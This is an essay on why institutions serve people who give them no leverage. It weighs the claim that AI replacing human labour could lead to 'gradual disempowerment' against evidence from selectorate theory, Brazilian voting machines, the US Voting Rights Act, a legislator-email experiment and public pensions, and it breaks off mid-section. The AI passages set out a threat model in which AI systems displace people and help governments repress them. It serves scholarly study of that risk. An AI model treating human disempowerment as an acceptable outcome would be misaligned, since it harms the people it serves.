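# Why institutions serve people who give them no leverage

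## The claim that institutions serve people because they need them

States run schools and hospitals, pay pensions, keep courts open and police the streets. Firms pay wages and, when skilled workers are scarce, add stock options and free meals. One long-standing explanation is self-interest, since a state needs taxpayers, soldiers, workers and votes, and a firm needs staff and customers. The general form of this explanation is the *dependence thesis*, that institutions serve people because, and to the extent that, they need something from them.

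The thesis has drawn new attention since 2025 because of what it implies about artificial intelligence. If AI systems take over work, administration and warfare, institutions will need far less from people. If that need was why institutions treated people well, they will no longer have a reason to. Yet institutions already look after many people who give them almost nothing. They pay pensions to people who will never work again, care for people with severe disabilities, house orphans and provide lawyers for prisoners whom most voters dislike. How seriously to take the warning about AI depends largely on why they do so.

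The argument depends on *leverage*, the power to make an institution worse off by withholding something it needs (labour, taxes, military service, votes, obedience) or by disrupting it. A person has *indirect leverage* when a parent, a church or an organised group puts pressure on an institution for that person's sake.

### The recent form of the argument

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) that, to the extent that human civilisation suits human interests, it does so mostly because people are extremely useful to economies, states and cultures. On this view, those systems can be expected to suit people less once human thinking stops being useful. This is called *gradual disempowerment*. People lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation, even if no AI system seizes power.

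Kulveit and several co-authors had made the full case in a paper shortly before. They distinguish two ways people keep institutions serving their interests. One is explicit control, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other is an implicit alignment that nobody designed. An institution that cannot function without human labour and judgement has to keep its people fed, reasonably well taught and free enough to do their jobs, whatever its leaders feel about them.

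According to this argument, a government that lives on income tax has a reason to want its citizens to earn, and one that depends on human officials and soldiers has to consider that officials may stall and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. If the revenue came from taxes on AI companies instead, and machines did the work of the officials and soldiers, elections might continue, but a government that ignored the voters or made the vote ineffective would face much milder consequences than it would today. On this view, explicit control through voting is reliable only while people also have the implicit control that comes from the government needing their taxes and work.

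A parallel argument is called the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their ordinary citizens worse than countries with more varied economies do. According to this argument, powerful actors care about people because people bring a return on investment, through taxes or profits, and because they affect the actor's hold on power, through votes or a credible threat of revolt. On this view, schools, roads, reliable courts and even unemployment benefits look like investments, since they make citizens more productive or more willing to take the risks that lead to new businesses. Similarly, a software company does its engineers' laundry because it expects a return from them.

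A person can give the state one of these reasons without the other. A pensioner brings it little economic return but may vote in every election, while a migrant worker pays tax and has no vote. AI also affects the two reasons differently. It removes the economic return directly, by doing people's work, but it leaves their right to vote in place, so the argument needs a further step to show that their political hold would weaken too. The usual step is the claim that cheap surveillance and autonomous weapons would let a government stop a revolt before it started.

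David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025 that Western states had treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us", and that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He attributes democracy more to competition between countries than to moral enlightenment. Countries that schooled their people and let them share in government, he argued, ended up with stronger armies and richer economies, which gave them an edge over their rivals.

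That last remark confuses need with leverage, which the thesis has to keep apart. Plantation owners needed the people they enslaved, and a dairy farmer needs cows. This kind of need gives an owner a reason to keep them alive and working, but very little reason to do more. People are treated better when they can withhold what the other side needs, and enslaved people had little ability to do so because their owners could force them to work. The dependence thesis is therefore plausible only as a claim about leverage, and people who are useful but easily forced are poor evidence for it.

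Duvenaud argues that citizens without jobs would have plenty of time to protest, and AI could help them organise. He expects governments to respond by restricting civil liberties, since a state that no longer needs people to travel to work can stop them from moving about without losing their labour. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, model a similar choice for leaders who face a revolutionary threat. Leaders can appease potential rebels with more public goods, or suppress the freedoms of assembly and information that rebels need to organise. Their choice depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from. The power to disrupt therefore leads a government to serve people only if it would find repression expensive.

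### Roots in political science

The claim that institutions serve people because they need them is older than AI. Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist, argued that European rulers built their states largely by making war. War required money and men, and rulers who could not seize them had to bargain for them by conceding rights and representation. Margaret Levi, a political scientist, assumed that rulers try to raise as much revenue as they can, limited by taxpayers' bargaining power and the cost of making them pay. A ruler who offers services and fair treatment spends less on enforcement, because taxpayers comply more readily when they think they are getting something in return and others are paying too.

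Selectorate theory is the most exact version of the political half of the thesis. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, describe every political system by two numbers. The selectorate, of size *S*, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader; in a mass democracy it is the electorate. The winning coalition, of size *W*, is the smallest group whose support the leader needs in order to stay. She can reward her supporters with private goods that only they receive, such as bribes and monopolies, or with public goods that everyone enjoys, such as the rule of law. Suppose she has $1000, which she can divide among her coalition or spend on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. A coalition of 10 will prefer the cash, at $100 each, but once the coalition exceeds 50, each share falls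 below $20 and members will prefer the public good. In the model, a supporter who defects to a challenger has a chance of *W*/*S* of a place in the new leader's lasting coalition. When the coalition is small and the selectorate is huge, that chance is low, so the leader can keep her supporters while giving them less.

People outside the coalition therefore get whatever spills over from it. A man with no vote, for example, still drinks the clean water that the coalition wanted for itself. Spillover must explain much of what people without leverage receive, but it can't explain a wheelchair or a place in a children's home, which go to one identified person at other people's expense. The model also lacks something the argument about AI needs, because the leader's resources arrive at the start of each round without anyone having to work to produce them. Selectorate theory therefore supports the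 claim that leaders serve those who can remove them, but it doesn't address whether they serve those who make them rich.

The evidence for this claim is weaker than it first looked. The theory's founders reported strong statistical support in a 2003 book, but Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, traced much of that support to an error. Coalition size and democracy are closely correlated (about 0.8), so a fair test has to hold democracy constant. The book's regressions included only the part of democracy that coalition size could not predict. This attributes any effect they share to coalition size and gives the same estimate as leaving democracy out. When Clarke and Stone included democracy itself, 33 of the 70 estimates they re-ran lost statistical significance or changed sign. The book had estimated that the largest coalitions add nearly 13.5 years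 of life expectancy, which Clarke and Stone judged more than four times too high. The estimated effect on government spending changed from positive to negative.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism of the method but held, from new tests, that coalition size does predict public goods and private benefits. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, introduced a new measure and compared it with eight common indicators of regime type across 30 measures of what governments provide. The dispute is central to the dependence thesis because "democracy" combines the leverage of voters with a free press, independent courts and a habit of regarding other citizens as equals. If good services accompany this combination, and no one can tell which part produces them, then the correlation supports rival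 explanations as much as it supports the dependence thesis.

Comparing different years of a single leader's time in office avoids some of this. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, in *Political Life Cycles*, find that the longer a leader stays in power, the more public goods and freedoms decline, a significant effect, and the larger the share of rewards that are private goods, such as opportunities for corruption. A population does not become much less useful as workers and taxpayers between a leader's second year and her tenth. The more likely cause is that she has less to fear from the people who could remove her, which fits the political half of the thesis but is not evidence for or against the economic half.

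### The steps of the argument

Set out in full, the case that AI will end good treatment looks like this:

1. Institutions, or the people who run them, do what helps them to survive and grow.
2. Serving people has helped them, because people supplied labour, taxes, soldiers, votes and obedience and could withhold them.
3. AI will supply what people now supply, and more cheaply.
4. Nothing else is strong enough to keep the service going.
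5. So institutions will serve people less as AI takes over, and in the end perhaps hardly at all.

The opening premise can rest on calculation or on selection. Calculation requires leaders to weigh what each group can do for them or to them. Under selection, states and firms that spend heavily on people they do not need fall behind those that spend on something else, even if nobody is cynical. Duvenaud relies mostly on selection. He worries less about any particular party than about competition forcing whichever party wins office to disempower the population. But selection works only where competition is fierce, and a rich state with few serious rivals can afford to spend a lot on people it does not need. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper by Kulveit and his co-authors, raises this objection about AI. It questions why the few dozen people in charge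 of the small number of leading countries and companies would compete so hard that they lost control themselves.

The same notes accept that states lose their incentive to look after citizens whose labour has no value, but disagree about who ends up powerless. They expect power to collect in the hands of some owners of capital, executives and officials, while Kulveit and his co-authors fear that humans in general will lose it. This is a serious dispute about AI, but it does not weaken the dependence thesis, because in either case a citizen with no capital and no office faces an institution that does not need her.

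The argument depends on premise 4 more than its brevity suggests, and writers on the subject often leave it unstated. Kulveit defends it by criticizing what he calls a shell game. When people are told that automation will destroy their economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute. When they are told that the state will lose interest in people whose labour and taxes it can do without, they answer that democratic institutions and cultural values will hold it to its duty. When they are told that culture may drift too, they turn back to economics or government. Kulveit grants that each answer is reasonable on its own, but he objects that the same loss of reliance on humans weakens all three systems at once.

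This is a fair warning against assuming that some other system will cope. But it supports premise 4 only if we already accept that culture's concern for people rests on their usefulness, which is the point in dispute. Perhaps it does, but a culture may also teach people to look after the helpless for reasons unrelated to usefulness. We can check whether any culture does so against the record of pensions, children's homes and disability support.

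### Three versions of the thesis

People who defend the dependence thesis do not all defend the same claim, and evidence that sinks one version may leave another afloat. A simple formula brings out the differences. Let *s* be the service that a group receives and *L* its leverage, direct and indirect together. Then

*s* = *b* + *mL*

where *b* is the *baseline service*, what the group would still receive with no leverage at all, and *m* is the *marginal effect of leverage*, the extra service that comes with each extra unit of it. Nobody can measure leverage in units, and the true relation is surely not a straight line. The formula serves only to keep *b* and *m* apart.

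In the strict version *b* is zero, so people with no leverage get no service. The bluntest versions of the intelligence curse argument come close to this. On that view, powerful actors don't care about anyone out of the goodness of their hearts, and people without economic power can expect, at best, to live on charity. One well-documented group that has no leverage and receives costly service for decades would refute the strict version, but it is hard to establish that a group has no leverage. Someone defending the claim can almost always find hidden leverage after the fact, because nearly everyone is related to someone who votes. A fair test therefore requires naming the supposed leverage in advance and checking whether service varies with it. For example, if parents' votes protect children, then children without parents should fare much worse, and by more than the loss of a parent's own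 care would explain.

In the marginal version, *m* is greater than zero, meaning that more leverage brings more service. The baseline can be at any level, even a generous one, so the existence of pensions or care homes does not count against this version. Most of the political science on the subject concerns this version. A group that gained leverage without getting more service, or lost leverage without getting less, would count against it, but such cases are hard to interpret. A country that gives the vote to a previously excluded group may already have come to respect that group, and that respect could explain both the vote and better schools for the group. Causation can also run from service to leverage, since healthy and educated people have more labour to withhold.

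The long-run version concerns where *b* comes from. Norms may lead an institution to serve people who have no leverage, perhaps for generations, but they last only while the institution depends on the population at large. Kulveit's summary reads most naturally this way. He says that usefulness is *most* of the reason for the fit between civilisation and human interests, and that systems, including culture, will become *less* aligned without it. Duvenaud adds that the baseline might also sink because keeping humans alive takes up resources with other uses. He thinks there could be a long and comfortable period while the machine economy grows, and that trouble starts when land or energy becomes scarce. He does not call this certain, and allows that people might go on collecting a small rent forever.

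Evidence against the long-run version is the hardest to find. Pensioners and disabled people who receive support today live in societies whose institutions depend heavily on other people, so their treatment cannot show what would happen if institutions no longer depended on anyone. Better tests would be states that have relied for decades on something other than their people, of which oil states are the nearest example, and norms that arose without any such dependence. Defenders of the long-run version also need to explain how long norms can outlast dependence, because without a limit no observation could count against the claim.

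Duvenaud offers two historical cases that bear on this claim, the English aristocracy and the monarchy. The aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. As he understands it, they ended up a little poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer. Kings went from absolute rulers to figureheads. He uses these cases to warn that formal ownership and authority do not protect people who have stopped mattering. That warning is about power, but the same history is rather comforting about service, since the English state went on protecting the estates of people it needed less and less, and still provides its monarch with palaces.

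### The people who contribute nothing

A reader commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* raised the obvious objection, asking why the predicted abandonment of humans had not already happened. The reader supposed that systems made up of people do not care about the individuals in them, least of all those who are not taxpayers, contributors, customers or members of the selectorate, and asked why modern economies then support so many non-participants. The reader granted that marginal workers may be worth keeping, because they cost little, might be useful later and keep money moving, but thought that plenty of other people were plainly a drain on resources.

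The first commenter to reply said that participants care about non-participants, since people look after those they love even at a loss. But this commenter also cautioned that history has many cases of genocide and eugenics against people whom others judged useless, often when resources were not short. Another commenter drew on selectorate theory to argue that citizens get what it suits their rulers to give them. On this view, rulers provide schools and roads when the country lives on skilled labour, but need neither when it has gold near its ports. This commenter thought that US citizens might find this harder to see than people from a country such as Belarus, where the rulers ignored crowds protesting against Lukashenko's claim to have won an election.

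The first reply contains two explanations that fit the same treatment today but would lead to different treatment later. Suppose a woman votes for better care homes because her mother lives in one. If the government improves the homes to win the daughter's vote, the mother depends on indirect leverage, and she loses her protection when that vote stops counting. If instead the people who run the government would not want to see anyone's mother neglected, the daughter's vote matters much less. The caution about eugenics also supports more than one conclusion. Some regimes killed people who posed no threat and cost little to keep, as the Nazi regime did with disabled people, which shows how badly things can go for those without leverage. It also shows that beliefs about who deserves to live can push treatment far from what a calculation of need would recommend, so other beliefs may be able to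 improve it.

The main rivals to the dependence thesis, as explanations of service to people without leverage of their own, are these:

- The *insurance motive*: people support a service because they may need it themselves later.
- Relatives who vote: people with leverage use it for family members who have none, which is the commonest kind of indirect leverage.
- Law: constitutions, statutes and courts oblige officials to serve people whom the government of the day would prefer to neglect.
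- *Legitimacy*: people obey an institution without force because they believe it has the right to rule, and open cruelty to the helpless could cost it that belief.
- *Altruism*: people care about the welfare of others for its own sake.
- *Norms*: people follow shared rules about how to treat the weak, partly because others expect it and penalise breaches.
- *Ideology*: people hold a body of belief about who is owed what, and why.

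Some of these explanations contradict only the strict version of the claim. The insurance motive and the votes of relatives explain why institutions serve people without leverage, but the institution still has to please somebody. Similarly, legitimacy matters to a ruler who needs obedience. Altruism, norms and ideology are different because they can motivate people who have nothing to gain, if they are in a position to act.

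### Which groups have no leverage

The table compares six groups that people often call powerless on each kind of leverage. It describes present-day conditions in broad terms, mainly in rich democracies, and individual countries differ.

| Group | Labour | Tax | Military service | Votes | Disruption or refusal to obey | Indirect leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired people | Little paid work; much unpaid care of grandchildren | Yes, on income, property and purchases | None | Strong; they often vote at high rates | Some, through protest | Adult children, unions, pensioners' organisations |
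| Children | None now; future workers | Almost none now; future taxpayers | None now; future recruits | None | Little | Strong where they have parents; otherwise charities and churches |
| Severely disabled people | Little or none | Little | None | A legal right in many countries, though some remove it from people under guardianship | Some, through organised protest; none for those who cannot communicate | Families, disability organisations, care providers |
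| Prisoners | Some, at very low pay and often under compulsion | Very little | Rare, though Russia has recruited prisoners for its war in Ukraine | Varies; some countries bar them | Riots and hunger strikes | Families, lawyers, religious and reform groups |
| Non-citizens | Often strong | Yes | In some armies | Rarely in national elections; sometimes in local ones | Strikes and protest, at the risk of deportation | Employers, citizen relatives, home governments |
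| Animals | Some working animals; many more raised for food | None | Dogs still serve; horses once did | None | Almost none | Owners, animal welfare organisations |

Only animals have almost no leverage, and even they have people who lobby for them. Retired people no longer have leverage through their labour, but they can still vote, so a large pension budget is weak evidence against even the strict version of the claim. Non-citizens are nearly the reverse case, with plenty of economic leverage and little political leverage, so they are useful for testing the economic and political halves of the claim separately.

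A state may pay for schools because it expects to tax the pupils in twenty years. This is ordinary dependence, only deferred, and it does not extend to children who will not live to adulthood or whose disabilities rule out paid work. Animals show the difference between being needed and having leverage more clearly than any human group does. The food industry depends on them completely, but they cannot strike or bargain. The industry's dependence therefore secures them feed and shelter until slaughter, and any protection beyond that has to come from people who want it for them.

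The table also treats each group as a unit, although leverage varies widely within every row. A disabled man with an energetic family and a well-organised charity behind him has more leverage than one who has outlived his relatives and cannot speak. A child with two parents who vote has more than an orphan, and a foreign engineer has more than an asylum seeker whom the law forbids to work. The strict version of the claim predicts that the man without relatives, the orphan and the asylum seeker will get next to nothing, while the marginal version predicts only that they will get less than the others in their row.

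## What happens when people gain or lose the vote

Changes in who can vote are a test of the marginal version of the dependence thesis, the claim that more leverage brings more service. Growing respect for a group may bring it both the vote and better services, so the useful cases are those where a group's voting power changed for reasons unrelated to what the officials serving the group thought of it.

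### A voting machine in Brazil

Brazil provides an unusually clear case. All its adults already had the vote in the 1990s, but roughly a quarter of the votes for state legislators went uncounted because they were blank or matched no candidate. Voters had to write a candidate's name or five-digit number on a paper ballot with only written instructions. About 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note, and the state of São Paulo had 1,265 candidates in 1998. The electoral authority then introduced a machine with a telephone-style keypad, which showed the candidate's photograph and warned voters if the number they typed matched no candidate. The authority wanted to make counting faster and cheaper, and the machine's head designer later said the drop in uncounted votes was a surprise.

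The authority had too few machines for the whole country in 1998, so it sent them only to municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, compared municipalities just above that cutoff with those just below it, which had similar income, schooling and literacy. The share of votes that counted was 78% just below the cutoff and about 12 percentage points higher just above it. Turnout was the same on both sides, and the gap did not appear in 1994, when everyone used paper, or in 2002, when everyone used machines. The gain was about 15 points in municipalities with high illiteracy and 9 points in the rest, so the people whose votes now counted because of the machines were mostly those with little schooling.

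Fujiwara then tested whether these people got more from the state. He looked at health care, because poorer Brazilians rely on the public system while richer ones often pay for private doctors. Let *S* be the share of a state's voters who lived in municipalities above the line. These voters switched to machines in 1998, and the remaining 1 − *S* switched in 2002. If effective votes raise health spending, it should grow faster in states with a high *S* after the 1998 election, and the other states should catch up after 2002. Few other causes would produce that reversal on the same dates.

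State health spending followed the pattern. Fujiwara estimates that a complete switch from paper to machines raised health care's share of a state's budget by 3.4 percentage points over eight years, a 34% increase on the average share. States did not spend more in total, and the money seems to have come out of administration and planning. Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share with at least seven prenatal visits rose by 7 points, though this estimate is imprecise. The share of their babies weighing under 2,500 grams at birth fell by 0.5 points from an average of 7.7%. Mothers with more schooling saw no significant change. If demand for health care had simply risen in those places, health spending by municipal governments would probably have followed the pattern too, but it did not.

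The new machines changed only how many poor people's votes counted. They did not make anyone a better worker or a bigger taxpayer, or change anyone's legal rights. Brazil is therefore very good evidence that institutions serve people better when those people have political leverage. However, the evidence comes from only 27 states, and Fujiwara warns that losses in areas he could not observe may have offset the gains in health.

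He also leaves open how the votes had their effect. Sitting politicians may have changed their behaviour to win them, or the new voters may have elected different politicians who already wanted to spend more on clinics. In the second case, the votes put these politicians in office, but they spent more because of their own beliefs. *Voting Technology, Franchise Extension, and the Political Budget Cycle*, a later study of Brazilian legislatures, finds that health spending peaks as elections approach. This looks more like an attempt to win votes, since a politician who cares about clinics for their own sake has no reason to care more in an election year.

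### The end of literacy tests in the US South

From the 1890s, southern US states used literacy tests, among other methods, to stop Black citizens from voting. White registrars ran the tests and could fail anyone they liked. When the federal Civil Rights Commission heard complaints in Alabama in 1958, 26 of the 33 Black complainants had finished high school and six had doctorates. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 ended the tests in the seven southern states that had them. Between 1964 and 1968, average Black registration in those states rose from 33.8% to 56.5%, while in the four southern states without tests it rose from 60% to 71.4%.

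Cascio and Washington, in *Valuing the Vote* (working paper 2012, journal article 2014), used this difference to study how state governments spent their money. They compared counties before and after the Act, counties with larger and smaller Black populations, and states with and without the tests. The comparison between states matters because attitudes to race were changing across the whole South in the 1960s. If counties with larger Black populations gained more where the tests ended than elsewhere, a general change in attitudes is a less likely explanation.

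Counties with larger Black populations gained more state money when the literacy tests ended. Each ten percentage points of Black population brought a county about 5% more per head, or 12.4% more for the average county in the states that had used the tests. Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) gives higher figures for the same research, 0.57% for each percentage point and 16.4% overall. Nearly three-quarters of the extra money was for education, and Cascio and Washington find that Black teenagers in the same counties also became more likely to be in school. A county where turnout rose by 10% could expect roughly 10% more state money.

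Nearly all the politicians who moved this money were white. No southern state had a Black governor in these years, and few had many Black legislators. Substantial gains in Black office-holding at state and federal level also came slowly (Bernini, Facchini and Testa 2017). Governor George Wallace of Alabama promised "segregation forever" in his 1963 inaugural address. In 1971 he declared that Alabama belonged to Black and white people alike, and he spent that term courting Black voters. The addition of several hundred thousand Black voters across the South is a simpler explanation than a change of heart, although he may have had one.

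Courts were also ordering schools to desegregate in this period, and the federal government was sending new money to poor districts. Cascio and Washington's results change little when they account for both and for local civil rights activism. It is harder to tell who benefited, because they measure money going to counties, and white residents shared in it. The rise in Black school enrolment suggests that at least some of the money reached Black children. Policing provides another check because some places elect their chief law officer and others appoint one. Equitable Growth, a US research organisation, describes work finding that Black Americans are more likely to get better treatment from the criminal justice system when they can vote for their sheriff.

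### Black schools after disenfranchisement

The literacy tests and poll taxes introduced in the late nineteenth century let researchers study what happens when people lose the vote. Naidu (2012), in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, which were likely to have similar land, crops and people but had different voting laws. Poll taxes and literacy tests each cut overall turnout by 8 to 22%. Naidu found that disenfranchisement reduced the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10 to 23%, with no significant effect on white schools.

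When American women won the vote in 1920, the benefits went mainly to children whose parents could vote. *Municipal Housekeeping* (Carruthers and Wanamaker, 2015) attributes up to a third of the rise in public school spending between 1920 and 1940 to women's suffrage. Other research links suffrage to better child health. But most Black southerners, including women, still could not vote, and white schools gained far more than Black schools.

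Naidu's case is especially useful because Black southerners lost the vote while landowners needed their labor as much as before. Their schools still got worse, so being needed was not enough to secure good treatment. Naidu finds that farm values per acre rose by 3.5% in disenfranchised counties even though the Black population fell by 4%. From these changes he estimates that Black workers as a group lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their annual income, while landowners gained 12%. The workers still had some economic leverage because they could move away, and the fall in population suggests that some did, but it was not enough to protect their schools or incomes.

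The argument about AI concerns the opposite case, in which people keep the vote but nobody needs their work. Brazil and the Voting Rights Act are somewhat reassuring, since in both cases votes led governments to do more for people whose economic value had not changed. But both governments still depended on the labour and taxes of the wider population, so neither case shows how much votes would achieve without that dependence.

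There are two reasons for caution about Naidu's figures. First, a legislature that took the vote from Black citizens may also have been more willing to cut their schools, in which case hostility would have caused some of the decline even if they had kept the vote. Comparing neighbouring counties reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because the hostile legislature governed only one side of the border. Second, white southerners were already using violence and fraud to keep Black people from voting before the laws existed. *A Poll Tax by any Other Name* (Jones, Troesken and Walsh, 2012) measures the effects of these informal methods as well as those of the laws. Where intimidation had already kept many Black people from voting, a study of the laws alone will miss part of what Black southerners lost.

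### Why a change in service does not reveal the baseline

All these studies measure the marginal effect *m*, while the strict version of the thesis is a claim about the baseline *b*. Suppose a state spends 100 units a head on a group with full leverage and 70 on a group with none. If leverage *L* runs from 0 to 1, then

*s* = 70 + 30*L*

The marginal effect is 30 and the baseline is 70. Now compare this state, A, with two others where leverage makes the same difference.

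| State | Service with no leverage | Service with full leverage | Gain from full leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 30 | 30 |

If a powerless group gained full leverage, a researcher would measure a gain of 30 in every state. The marginal version is true in all of them, but the strict version is true only in C. The Brazilian and southern results therefore don't prove that states serve only those who can hurt them, because they measure the 30 and not the 70.

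Percentages are a little more informative because they relate the change to the starting level. A group that lost all its leverage would lose 30% of its service in A, 50% in B and 100% in C. Black schools in the South lost between 10 and 23% of their teachers per child. On the face of it, this resembles A and counts against the strict version. Autocracies that pay pensions to people whose votes cannot remove anyone also seem to count against it.

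But Black southerners still had some leverage after losing most of their votes, because they were valuable as workers and had some ability to move elsewhere. Suppose that leverage accounts for 30 of the 100 units of service a group receives in state A, with 15 coming from the vote and 15 from labour. If the group loses only the vote, service will fall to 85. A researcher who treats the vote as the group's only leverage will put the baseline at 85, when it is really 70. The error would be larger still if service held up well while people had some leverage left and then collapsed when they lost the last of it.

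The other two cases have the same limitation. Even with paper ballots, about three-quarters of votes in Brazil's less literate municipalities were valid, so the poor there were far from powerless before voting machines were introduced. Before the Voting Rights Act, southern states with literacy tests gave local governments an average of $356 per person, in 2009 dollars. That figure covers everyone in a county, including white voters, so it does not show what a Black resident without a vote received.

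### A letter from outside the district

Researchers can get closer to the baseline by watching how officials treat people who cannot reward or punish them. A Black state legislator suggested a way to do this when the political scientist David Broockman asked him for proof that he cared more about Black people than his white colleagues did. The legislator said that he always replied to letters from Black people outside his district, and that white legislators did not.

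In an earlier study, *Do Politicians Racially Discriminate Against Constituents?*, Butler and Broockman sent legislators requests for help with registering to vote, from senders with Black-sounding or white-sounding names. White and Black Democrats were both more responsive to constituents of their own race who shared their party. The study could not establish whether these legislators felt solidarity with those constituents or expected to need their votes.

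For *Black Politicians Are More Intrinsically Motivated to Advance Blacks' Interests*, Broockman emailed all 6,928 US state legislators in late 2010 as "Tyrone Washington", a name that strongly suggests a Black man. In each email, Washington wrote that he had lost his job and asked how to get unemployment benefits. Broockman randomly varied only whether Washington claimed to live in the legislator's district or in a distant city in the same state.

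Suppose a legislator values replying to a message at *pE* + *I*, where *E* is the electoral reward, *p* is how far this particular sender can affect that reward, and *I* is the legislator's own wish to help. Moving the sender out of the district lowers *p* but doesn't change the sender's need or the legislator's wish to help. A sharp fall in replies therefore means that legislators were answering largely for electoral reasons, while little or no fall means that they had some other motive.

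Broockman had 5,593 cases after exclusions, mostly of legislators who might have heard about the email from colleagues. Legislators replied to 55.5% of emails from inside their district and 28.9% of those from outside. When the sender lived outside the district, the reply rate fell by 27.5 percentage points among non-Black legislators and 14.7 points among the 364 Black legislators.

Broockman's estimates imply that Black legislators replied to about 46% of emails from their own district and 32% of those from outside it, while non-Black legislators replied to about 56% and 29%. The reply rate fell less for Black legislators mostly because they answered fewer of their own constituents. Only about 3 points of the difference come from their answering more outsiders. But the two groups represented very different places. When Broockman compared legislators from the same party whose districts had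 similar incomes and Black populations, both groups answered their own constituents at similar rates, but non-Black legislators were much less likely to answer outsiders. This supports his conclusion that Black legislators had a stronger personal desire to help.

The reply rate to outsiders matters more for the baseline than the gap between the two groups of legislators. If we treat constituents as having full leverage and outsiders as having none, people without leverage still got about half as many replies. Broockman calls the number "surprisingly high". The result fits the marginal version, since a vote nearly doubled the chance of a reply. It counts against the strict version, which predicts almost no replies to outsiders.

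An outsider may still have some leverage. A legislator might hope to run for statewide office, or worry about a reputation for ignoring people. Broockman checked whether such hopes could explain the difference between Black and non-Black legislators. The difference persisted when the sender claimed to live more than 200 miles away, and in states where Black Democrats had little prospect of winning statewide. These checks make calculation a less likely explanation of the difference between the groups, but some replies to outsiders may still have been calculated.

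The experiment also cannot separate altruism from a norm that officials answer their mail. It did not include a sender with a white-sounding name, because there were too few Black legislators to divide into more groups, so it cannot show whether those legislators would have done as much for any unemployed stranger. Replying also took little effort, since the median answer was about 50 words long. Many officials who would write that much to a stranger might not vote to spend thousands of dollars a year on his care.

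## Pensions: workers who expect to grow old

Public pensions cost a country a large share of its income every year, and the money goes to people who have mostly stopped working. In 1995 they cost 4.5% of GDP in the United States, 13% in Italy, 16.5% in France and over 20% in Sweden (Galasso and Profeta, 2002, *The political economy of social security*). Most public schemes are *pay-as-you-go*, so a tax on this year's wages pays for this year's pensions and the state saves nothing for the workers who pay the tax.

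If governments pay pensions because they fear retired people's votes, then pensions fit the dependence thesis, despite appearing to contradict it. Rulers may instead promise pensions to buy the loyalty of people who are still working, or workers may support pensions because they expect to need one themselves, which is the insurance motive. In all three explanations, someone with leverage wants the state to pay, but only in the first is that person the pensioner.

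### The votes of the old

Older Americans have political leverage today. Politicians contact them at a significantly higher rate than younger voters, according to *Making Things Happen* (2003), a Harvard Magazine piece on *How Policies Make Citizens* by the political scientist Andrea Campbell. In most areas of politics, richer people are more active than poorer ones, but Campbell's *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (2002) found the reverse for Social Security, the US public pension. Retired people on lower incomes, who depend on it more, were more likely than richer ones to write letters about it and to vote or give money because of it. A government that cut the pension would therefore face opposition from the retirees who depend on it most.

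This explains why the pension is hard to cut, but not why it exists. Older people were once among the poorest Americans and had very little political power. In the early twentieth century, men usually worked as long as they could and then relied on family or charity. *Will social security survive the baby boom?* (Cooley and Soares, 1996) reports that only about 6% of the population was over 65 when Congress created Social Security in 1935, and dates the scheme's fairly broad coverage to the early 1950s. Campbell argues that the pension itself did much to make older people politically active. A brief on her book from the Scholars Strategy Network, an association of researchers, adds that Social Security narrowed the gaps in political activity between rich and poor retirees. Much of older people's leverage therefore came after the pension it is supposed to explain.

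Old people had some political power in 1935. A retired doctor, Francis Townsend, had organised a mass movement for a pension of $200 a month, and it frightened many members of Congress. But giving old people benefits did not reliably win their votes. The 1935 law also paid for Old-Age Assistance, a benefit for old people in poverty. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* finds that this benefit brought elderly Republicans out to vote and so lost votes for President Roosevelt in Republican-leaning counties.

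Comparisons between countries also support the voting explanation less than they first appear to. Galasso and Profeta report that countries with a larger share of old people spend a larger share of GDP on pensions. Votes could produce that result, but so could a larger number of pensioners, since twice as many pensioners on the same pension cost twice as much. If the old were using their numbers to get a better deal, spending per head should rise too. The studies that Galasso and Profeta review find either no significant relation between spending per head and the share of old people, or that spending per head rises and then falls as that share grows.

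The old are also a minority of voters almost everywhere. They may succeed because they concentrate on a single issue. In a model by the economists Casey Mulligan and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, older workers earn less because their skills are out of date, so they give up less by retiring, and once retired they have time to lobby, while the young resist only weakly because they will be old one day. If this is right, people can gain political leverage by losing their economic usefulness, at least while a government has to listen to them. But the model, like most other explanations of pensions in a democracy, still depends on the young accepting pensions.

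### Pensions to keep workers loyal

The German Empire passed the first national law on old-age pensions in 1889, at the urging of its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck. Workers and employers contributed, the state added a subsidy, and the pension began at 70, an age that most workers did not reach. There were too few people over 70 for their votes to matter much. Bismarck was worried about younger men, who could strike, riot and vote for the socialists, whose party organisations he had banned in 1878. He hoped that workers would be less inclined to overthrow the state if they expected a pension from it.

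The workers who paid contributions had the leverage in this case, and old people benefited because those workers were promised pensions for their own old age. The law did not win the workers over quickly. In the election of 1890 the socialists took almost 20% of the vote, about twice their share in 1887.

Bismarck's plan could work only if workers cared about money they might receive decades later and trusted the state to pay it. Such workers have a reason to support pensions whether or not a ruler is trying to buy their loyalty.

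### A bargain between generations

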